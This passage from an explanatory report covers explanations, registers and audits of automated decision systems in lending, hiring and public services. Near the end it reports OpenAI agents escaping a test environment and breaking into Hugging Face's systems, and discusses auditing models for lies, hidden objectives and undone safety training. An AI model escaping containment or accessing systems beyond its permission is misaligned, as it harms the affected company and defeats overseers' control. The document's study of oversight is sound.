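A bank can produce all these explanations by running the model on altered facts, without describing how the model works. Counterfactuals are therefore practical for complex models and reveal little of a trade secret, but they also leave a lot out. Under this bank's rule, one missed payment counts against an applicant as much as £15,000 less income. Someone who earns £30,000 and has never missed a payment gets the loan, while the applicant, who earns £40,000, does not. She would want to know this if she contested the rule, but neither explanation in the table shows it, or shows that the formula ignores her savings.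 To notice an omission like that, she needs a list of all the facts the bank used.

A counterfactual can also describe a model accurately when the model is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a lending model also rated Capricorns as more trustworthy, a counterfactual about the applicant's star sign would be accurate. The advice may also go out of date. If the bank raises its threshold to 65 before she applies again, she will need an income of £47,500 instead of £45,000.

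### Teachers who could not recompute their scores

The applicant in the example could check her score with a calculator if the bank gave her the formula, but teachers in Houston, Texas, had no way to check theirs. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated them partly by a value-added score, which compares the growth in their students' test results with the state average for the same grade or course. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and a union and nine teachers sued.

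According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), each teacher received a general description of the scoring method and a list of the students linked to them. A teacher could therefore spot a student she had never taught, but she couldn't see the code or the test results of all the other students in the comparison. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores.

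Finding an error might not have helped a teacher much, because the district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. Yet a tiny difference could change a teacher's rating. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty) and put anyone below −2 in the lowest of five categories, so teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 got different ratings.

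The teachers argued that they couldn't check the calculation and that value-added scores were a poor measure of teaching. The judge, Stephen Smith, rejected the second argument. The US Constitution requires only that such a method be rational, even if crude, and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

Smith allowed the first argument to go forward, finding that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were calculated correctly. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. A description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough in that case, and Smith saw no reason it should be enough for teachers. He would not have forced SAS to reveal its secrets, though. He wrote that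 if a public employer can't dismiss people fairly using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

The district settled in October 2017. According to a union press release reproduced in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), it agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Earlier federal court challenges to value-added scores had failed, according to Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher who gave evidence in the case.

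### The refused phone contract

In Austria, a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

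An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, so CK went back to court. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the agency had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer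 a contract. The rule can therefore cover a credit agency that only supplies a score, even though the phone company makes the final decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that material, CK might have been able to check her score, which the Houston teachers could not do with theirs.

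The Court of Justice set a different standard, ruling that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A detailed account of every step would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, which most people couldn't understand.

The vague answer about "equal weighting" was also inadequate, because it didn't explain the result that led to the refusal. If the Vienna court confirms that this result differed from the one CK received, the agency has to explain the difference.

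The Court suggested that it might be acceptable to explain the decision by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. They had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the Court has now recognised one.

CK has a separate right to see the personal data the agency holds about her, which may be more useful for finding errors than a counterfactual. In the loan example, a copy of the applicant's data would include the missed payment even if the bank mentioned only her income in its explanation.

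Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

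CK may therefore receive an explanation in plain language while a judge sees the formula. She can't recompute her score from such an explanation, so she depends on the judge or the authority to check that the explanation matches what the agency did. The Court of Justice of the European Union left her case for the national court to decide, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains.

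### Credit-refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit even if they use no automated system. Under Regulation B, which implements the credit law mentioned in the first section, they must give the applicant either specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days (America's Credit Unions, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is insufficient under the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

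The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on US lending rules, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant. Lenders must name factors they actually scored, even if the connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, as with the age of a car. According to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

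Lenders also have some freedom in how they select the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which select the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods could work as follows for the applicant who scored 50. She received 80 points for her income and lost 30 for the missed payment.

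| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for missed payments | How far below average she is on income | How far below average she is on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 74 | −12 | Not below (6 points above) | 18 points |
| All applicants | 120 | −15 | 40 points | 15 points |

The missed payment is the only reason under the first method, but income comes first under the second. A real score has many more factors, so the missed payment might not be among the top four reasons under the second method. Shapley values depend on the comparison group in the same way.

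Lenders don't have to say how much a factor counted or how far the applicant was from approval, so these notices are better suited to correcting errors than to contesting a rule or planning a new application. An applicant who has never missed a payment knows that something is wrong if the notice lists "missed payments". If the information came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell her so, and she then knows where to look. The lender must still give its specific reasons, even after telling her that it used a report.

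The duty to give reasons still applies, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice on automated lending. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In the 2023 circular, which Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB warned that vague or overly broad reasons do not comply with the law. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and explained how lawyers could still use them in court. The withdrawals did not change Regulation B or the official commentary.

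### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a case where a loan officer considers a score and then decides for herself. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

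The refused applicant could learn from this that the loan officer followed the software's score and never looked at a letter from her employer. But "main elements" is a loose standard, and Article 86 doesn't expressly require the bank to give her the formula, the weights or a counterfactual.

It is also unclear whether she can use this right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed parts of the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind, including the rules for classifying them, apply only from 2 December 2027.

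Article 86 was not postponed, but the dates alone don't show whether an applicant has had a right to an explanation since August 2026. She could argue that she has, because the article refers to a list of systems already in the Act. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

| | US credit notice | GDPR right | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions it covers | Credit refusals and other adverse credit decisions | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Decisions with serious effects based on a listed high-risk system |
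| Who has to act first | The lender | The affected person, who asks for an explanation | The affected person, who asks for an explanation |
| What the person learns | The principal reasons | How the system used her data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Status | In force, with less official guidance since May 2025 | In force, as interpreted in February 2025 | Start date passed in August 2026, practical effect uncertain |

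The GDPR may change too. A broader EU proposal on data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Do reasons lead to successful challenges?

There is little evidence that giving people reasons for an automated decision helps them check it. In the Houston opinion, Smith quotes the US Supreme Court on two purposes of a fair procedure, to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly and to reduce the risk of mistakes. A survey that finds people more satisfied with a decision after reading the reasons is evidence only about the first purpose. A polite and convincing explanation could even discourage someone from challenging a mistake.

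The court cases don't show whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. The Houston teachers succeeded because nobody could give them an adequate explanation. CK received an explanation, but it was misleading, and more than five years after the 2019 ruling she was still trying to get a proper one. She established a right to an explanation, but not to a phone contract. Wachter and colleagues argue for counterfactuals but did not test whether people who receive them overturn more wrong decisions.

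Giving someone a reason leads to a correction only if they read it, recognise the mistake and challenge it, and the institution then reverses its decision. In an invented example, a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of an error in their records. Of those 50, 40 read the notice, 20 recognise the error, 10 complain with proof and 8 get the decision reversed. If a more specific notice helped 36 of the 40 readers recognise the error, and the same proportions went on to complain and succeed, about 14 would get a reversal. If the bank refused to recalculate anyone's score, nobody would get a reversal, even with the more specific notice.

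The share of complaints that succeed would be a poor measure of this improvement. In the example, with the original notice, 10 people complain and 8 win, a success rate of 80 percent. With the specific notice, 18 people with real errors complain. If it also prompts 82 people with accurate records to complain, the success rate falls to about 14 percent, although the bank corrects more errors. A better test would be to send different notices to randomly chosen applicants, check everyone's records independently, and count both the wrong refusals each notice helped to reverse and the correct refusals the bank reversed by mistake.

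## Publishing how a system works

Reasons let a refused applicant check only her own case, whereas publication is meant to let other people check the system. Suppose a council publishes a page about the software it uses to rank people waiting for housing. A statistician at a housing charity reads it and notices that the software marks people down for moving often. She shows that this pushes people who have fled violence down the list, and the elected councillors order their staff to stop using how often people have moved.

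Publication corrects a fault only if the entry appears, someone able to judge it reads it, that reader finds the fault, and someone has the power to force a change. If each of these happens half the time, publication corrects one fault in 16. Making every council publish would raise that only to one in 8. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) likewise treats transparency as a means to accountability that doesn't guarantee it.

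### The UK register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that UK public bodies fill in to describe their automated systems. The government introduced it in November 2021 and publishes the completed records online. Each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. A minister's November 2025 answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), lists what a record must contain, including how the system contributes to decisions, how people oversee it, its technical specifications and its risk assessments.

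Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples of published records. One covers the Met Office's weather supercomputer. Another describes software that rates garages offering roadworthiness tests, so that inspectors know which to visit first. A reader of the second record might ask how often inspectors find violations at high-rated garages compared with low-rated ones. She needs inspection results to answer that, and a description of the software can't replace them.

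Few bodies used the template at first. In March 2024 the register held seven records, and only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied, as Computer Weekly reported. By January 2025 it held 33. Two months later, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, criticised the slow progress. In July a minister gave the number as over 70 (Parallel Parliament reproduces this answer too), although the answer from November gave it as "over 36". The latest figure is 125, from *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's website.

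The same post reports that by the end of 2025 the government had published a record for every relevant system that its departments had identified by March of that year. The departments compiled the list themselves, and it leaves out the public bodies attached to them. It also covers only systems that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, for instance where disclosure could harm law enforcement, commercial interests or safety. An outsider therefore can't tell from the 125 records how many systems are missing.

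### Systems that nobody lists

The Australian Information Commissioner's office identified 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and searched their websites in October 2025. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them.

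Some of the other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with the authority to automate decisions may not use it. But the reviewers found outside evidence that two of them did automate decisions. One regulator had stated that it didn't use AI without human oversight, while software calculated the fees in its online portal. The statement could still be true, because a fee calculator may not count as AI. A register that covers only AI will miss systems like this, even though a wrong formula could overcharge everyone who uses the portal.

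Australian agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI. A year after these statements became mandatory, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described many of them as hard to find or uninformative.

New York City has a similar problem with its own systems. In 2026 the state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, followed up a 2023 review of the city's AI use. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city's inventory of AI tools was still incomplete and relied on agencies to report their own, although the city said its March list contained a record number. The city also had no formal process for hearing the public's concerns, so a resident who spotted a fault in an entry might not have known where to report it.

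### New York's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish results as well as a description. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated systems for hiring or promotion has had to commission an annual independent audit, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit compares how people of different sexes and races fare.

The main result is the impact ratio:

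impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

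Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study had found that 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both results can be true because one low ratio is enough to count an audit in the 53 percent. If an audit contains 18 ratios and each has a 4 percent chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is about 52 percent. In small groups, some ratios will be low by chance.

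The ratio also depends on applicants whose sex or race the auditor knows. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate. If a applicants in the group are known, s of them advanced and x applicants are unknown, then:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

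Suppose the example has another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 are women and none advanced, the women's rate is 40 / 150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio falls to 0.53. If all 50 are women and all advanced, the rate is 90 / 150, or 0.6, and the ratio rises to 1.2. So women could be at a large disadvantage, or none, when the published ratio is 0.8.

Under these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

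When software scores candidates, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, then 5 percent of the women and 15 percent of the men get interviews. The ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the employer doesn't have to publish it.

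An employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the software treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

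### Why so few audits appeared

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the documents the law requires. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the results for the 267 of these employers that had New York vacancies at the time: 14 audit reports (5 percent) and 12 notices (4 percent).

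The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some documents, although the researchers also asked employers to correct errors. A job-seeker would probably give up sooner. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that most of the employers that complied had buried the information among other disclosures or written it in jargon. Gerchick and colleagues knew what they were looking for and still needed hundreds of hours of searching, partly because the city kept no central collection. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so people could compare the two only if someone had saved a copy of the old one.

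A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Suppose an employer gives an interview 45 percent of the weight, the software's score 40 percent and the application form 15 percent. It doesn't have to publish anything unless it also uses the score to overrule its interviewers. An outsider can't see these weights, so she can't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) reports that the narrow definition let most employers decide the law didn't apply to them.

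Employers with poor results have the most reason to reach that conclusion, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement up to June of that year ineffective. According to DLA Piper's summary, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It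 has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### When publication leads to gaming

People can use published information to get a better decision as well as to find faults. Suppose a bank announces that it lends to anyone who scores at least 60. A loan is worth 100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs her 10 in money and effort. If she is d points short, raising her score to 60 brings her:

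100 − 10d

An applicant who scores 53 gains 100 − 70 = 30 by adjusting. One who scores 45 would lose 50, so she doesn't adjust. Everyone less than 10 points below the threshold gains by adjusting, and someone exactly 10 points below breaks even.

Secrecy can discourage this. If the applicant with 53 points thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 60 or 80, spending 70 to reach 60 points gives her only a 50% chance of a loan, and she would lose 20 on average.

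Whether the bank's decisions get worse depends on what applicants change. Suppose 300 applicants already score at least 60, and 270 of them would repay. Another 100 score between 51 and 59, and 40 of them would repay. A decision is right if the bank lends to someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted.

| What the 100 people below the threshold do | Loans repaid | Defaults | Correct refusals | Right decisions out of 400 |
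|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 270 | 30 | 60 | 330 |
| All raise their scores, but only 40 would repay, as before | 310 | 90 | 0 | 310 |
| All raise their scores by improving their finances, and 90 repay | 360 | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Only the 40 who would repay raise their scores | 310 | 30 | 60 | 370 |

Keeping a friend's money in an account for a week leads to the result in the second row, and paying off old debts can lead to the result in the third. Accuracy falls only if people's scores rise but their ability to repay doesn't.

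Even then it may not fall, as the last row shows. Someone who has just moved from abroad may have a low score only because she has no credit record. If she takes out a credit card and pays it off every month, her score comes to reflect how reliable she already was.

The bank could respond to gaming by raising the threshold to 70. If a point costs everyone the same, only people who started above 60 can gain by reaching 70, so the bank lends to almost the same people as before anyone adjusted. But those who started between 61 and 69 have to spend 10 to 90 each to get a loan they would have got anyway. If some people can buy points for 5 instead of 10, they can start as low as 51 and still gain, so the higher threshold favours people who can raise their scores cheaply.

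### Who should see the criteria

In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review, Talbert (2026) distinguishes disclosure to regulators from disclosure of the decision criteria to the people a system evaluates. He considers disclosure to those people risky when three conditions hold together: they have strong incentives to adjust, they have the technical skill to work out how inputs affect decisions, and the system measures something different from the outcome it is meant to achieve. His examples are credit scores and search rankings. Both gave rise to industries that help people raise their score or ranking without improving what it stands for.

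When all three conditions hold, Talbert would show the details only to regulators, auditors and approved researchers. He compares this with the US Census Bureau's secure data centres, where researchers work with sensitive records that the public can't see. People would still learn that an automated system was involved and what general kinds of information it used. They could also challenge the result, though he accepts that this is harder without the details.

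There are also broader reasons to give full access only to oversight bodies. Publishing the data a system learned from can expose private information, and publishing its code can help competitors and people who want to game the system. The public may gain little, since few people can understand a complex model even with full access to it. The risks depend on what an institution publishes. For example, it can list the kinds of data a system uses without exposing anyone's records.

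In the working draft *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, Cofone and Strandburg argue that the risk of people gaming a system justifies keeping it secret in far fewer cases than is usually assumed. Disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if the score is a loose measure of what the decision-maker wants, people can change the disclosed facts, the change is worth making, and it raises their score without making them more deserving.

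Many facts fail at least one of these tests. An applicant can't change her age. She already knows that income matters to a bank, so being told this gives her no new way to game the score, though learning the exact weight given to income might. Cofone and Strandburg also consider a law school that interviews only candidates above a certain admission test score. Announcing the cut-off encourages candidates to prepare, and whether that is harmful depends on whether the preparation also makes them better law students.

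They add that a decision-maker can often choose a measure that is harder to game. If the bank looks at an applicant's balance on a single day, £5,000 from a friend raises the figure by £5,000. If the bank uses the average balance over a year, the same money kept for a week raises it by about £96.

The two sides agree on much of this. Talbert also requires a gap between the measure and the outcome, and his conditions would allow disclosure of many systems. They differ more on whom to trust. Cofone and Strandburg warn that an institution may claim to fear gaming to hide bias or careless design, and they would sometimes require disclosure even if people could game the system. Talbert worries more about people who can adapt faster than the institution can change its rules. But he doesn't attribute either of his examples to a disclosure law, and people can learn how a score works by watching it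 change, so keeping the formula secret may prevent less gaming than he suggests.

Much of what public schemes disclose is of little use for gaming a system. A candidate can't raise her own score by knowing that women's impact ratio is 0.8. OpenGlobalRights' *Why does algorithmic transparency matter and what can we do about it?* describes Chile's guidelines, which call for a system's name, purpose, version, owner and types of data, along with a way to complain. A public body could publish all of that without revealing a threshold. The garage ratings are a harder case because, if garages knew which patterns raise their rating, some might test cars more carefully, while others might only make their records look normal.

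### When the regulator fails to act

Restricting disclosure to regulators works only if they use what they receive. If they don't, the public may be the only other check. There is some support for this argument in New York, where the responsible department found one problem in 32 published audits and the Comptroller's staff could compare that result with public documents. Students and outside researchers had already used such documents to show how little the law was producing.

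Talbert argues that public disclosure leaves the enforcement problem to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. He would give regulators more power and require institutions to report to them, in confidence, any statistically significant differences in how a system treats groups. The New York case also supports part of his argument. The students could count missing audits but couldn't fine anyone, and it took another public authority to get the department to promise changes. But if the reports had been confidential, outsiders couldn't have discovered that the department was missing most of the problems. His proposal is also compatible with publishing impact ratios, because the ratios don't disclose the criteria.

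Officials don't always release information voluntarily. OpenGlobalRights describes civil society groups in Colombia and Spain that had to go to court after public bodies refused to disclose details of automated systems. It also claims that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly investigated families for fraud, could have been prevented if people had known about the software. That is possible, but someone would also have had to recognise the fault and make officials stop. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed in its accounts that it was using machine learning to flag benefit payments. But Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* objects that the department planned to expand the system without publishing an analysis of its effects on equality.

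In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Smith (2025) explains why finding a fault may not lead to a correction. A public body may buy software from one company that uses another company's data, so each of the three can blame the others. Officials may also treat a completed form as proof that they have complied with the law, even if the system is unfair.

People who feel the effects of a system and have somewhere to complain can force a change without a register. In November 2025, Australia made an automated tool mandatory for deciding how much aged-care funding people qualify for. Some people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened, and the tool put them in a lower funding class. Human assessors could not overrule it. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the health department received 834 requests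 for internal review, the Ombudsman began an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. As of that July 2026 report, the lower house had not yet passed the bill.

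## Access for auditors and regulators

Complaints can show that a system is doing harm, but finding out why usually requires access to the system. What an auditor can find depends on the kind of access she has. Black-box access lets her enter inputs and read the outputs. White-box access gives her the whole model, including its weights, and grey-box access is anything in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as documents, code and training data.

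### What each kind of access can reveal

The table applies these levels to the bank's lending software. It also includes outcome data, because neither the model nor its documents can show who repaid.

| What the auditor gets | Faults she can find | Faults she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (she enters test applications and reads the scores) | Different scores for applicants who differ only in a fact that shouldn't matter | Failures on inputs she doesn't think of trying |
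| Outcome data (past scores and who repaid) | Scores that are too high or too low, overall or for one group | Mistakes about refused applicants, who never had a loan to repay |
| Documents and training data | Biased or mislabelled examples, test results the developer ignored | Anything the developer didn't record, and whether the finished model learned the bias |
| Weights | Hidden abilities, rare triggers, the part of the model that causes a fault | Harm that comes from how staff use the score |

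Querying a system can prove that it has a fault, but not that it has none. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen applications and sees no failures. If the software failed on one application in 1,000, she would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so the true rate is probably lower. But she could easily have missed a rarer fault, such as one with an unusual trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that an auditor's results also depend on the techniques she uses to draw out the behaviour.

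An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would change the output most, instead of searching by trial and error. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models.

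Weights may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If she can only query it, she can only collect examples of answers that seem fine. If she has the model's activations and no classifier can predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, she has better evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to the user's politics.

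Casper and colleagues wrote before most of the experiments described earlier, in which tools that read a model's internals often gave investigators little help. The teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective audit had the training data as well as the weights, so the weights alone might not have been enough. Training data can also be valuable without the weights. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

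Queries have an advantage over documents because they test the actual system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Companies have sometimes treated it as sufficient. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

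### Access compared with more data

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors benefit from access to a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it had access to, and how many queries it could make.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network reduced the error much more than access to the model's internals did. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

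In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries she made (AUC 0.50). Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to its three hidden layers together raised it by about 0.11 more.

The last task was to recognise lies by four openly available language models. Auditors reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and access to one hidden layer. Even with full access and all the examples, their AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training examples. An auditor who tests a lie detector only on familiar kinds of lies will therefore greatly overrate it.

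The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and made-up data, so the exact figures won't apply to a bank or a chatbot. The cheating developer also reported real internal values for the wrong input and didn't try to forge values that would fit the right one. The results still give a regulator a reason to decide what she is looking for before she argues about access. She should ask for more records if she wants to compare approval rates, but more answers of the same kind won't help if she suspects that the company is giving her false ones.

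### The access auditors actually get

An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A business that uses another company's model may have logs of what the model did, but not its weights or training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the most capable models rely on public information and products. Developers who share more usually do so under private contracts and can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

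The terms of access can be very restrictive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

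Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important.

Developers have reason to be cautious, since a leaked model could reveal trade secrets or help criminals. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person. These arrangements leave some risk of a leak, but they weaken the argument that the need for secrecy rules out an audit.

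### A regulator who sees only a summary

A regulator may be entitled to see a bank's model and still be unable to follow it. She could ban models too complex to read in full, or allow them and check a short summary of each. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out when each policy is better.

In their model, the lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also has another goal, such as a smaller gap between majority and minority applicants. She sees a summary of how the lender's score depends on a few facts, and she can dictate its contents. The lender follows her instructions on those facts and does what it likes with everything else.

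An invented example shows how this works. It uses two unrelated facts, each true of half the applicants. Each number is how many points a fact adds to an applicant's estimated risk of default if it is true, or subtracts if it is false.

| Fact | Points the lender wants | Points the regulator wants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 10 | 10 |
| Moved in the past year | 6 | 2 |

The regulator wants moving to count for less because minority applicants move more often. Suppose a simple model can use only one fact and a summary can describe only one. The last column shows the average squared difference between the resulting scores and those she wants.

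| Policy | Points for a missed payment | Points for moving | Distance from the regulator's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Complex model, with a summary of missed payments | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Simple model that uses only missed payments | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Complex model, with a summary of moving | 10 | 2 | 0 |

A summary meant to describe the lender's model as fully as possible would cover missed payments, because they affect the score most. But the regulator and the lender already agree about missed payments, so this summary would achieve nothing. Banning complex models would work better, because the lender would then ignore moves altogether, which is closer to what the regulator wants than counting them for 6 points. A summary of how the model counts moves, which the two disagree about, would work better still.

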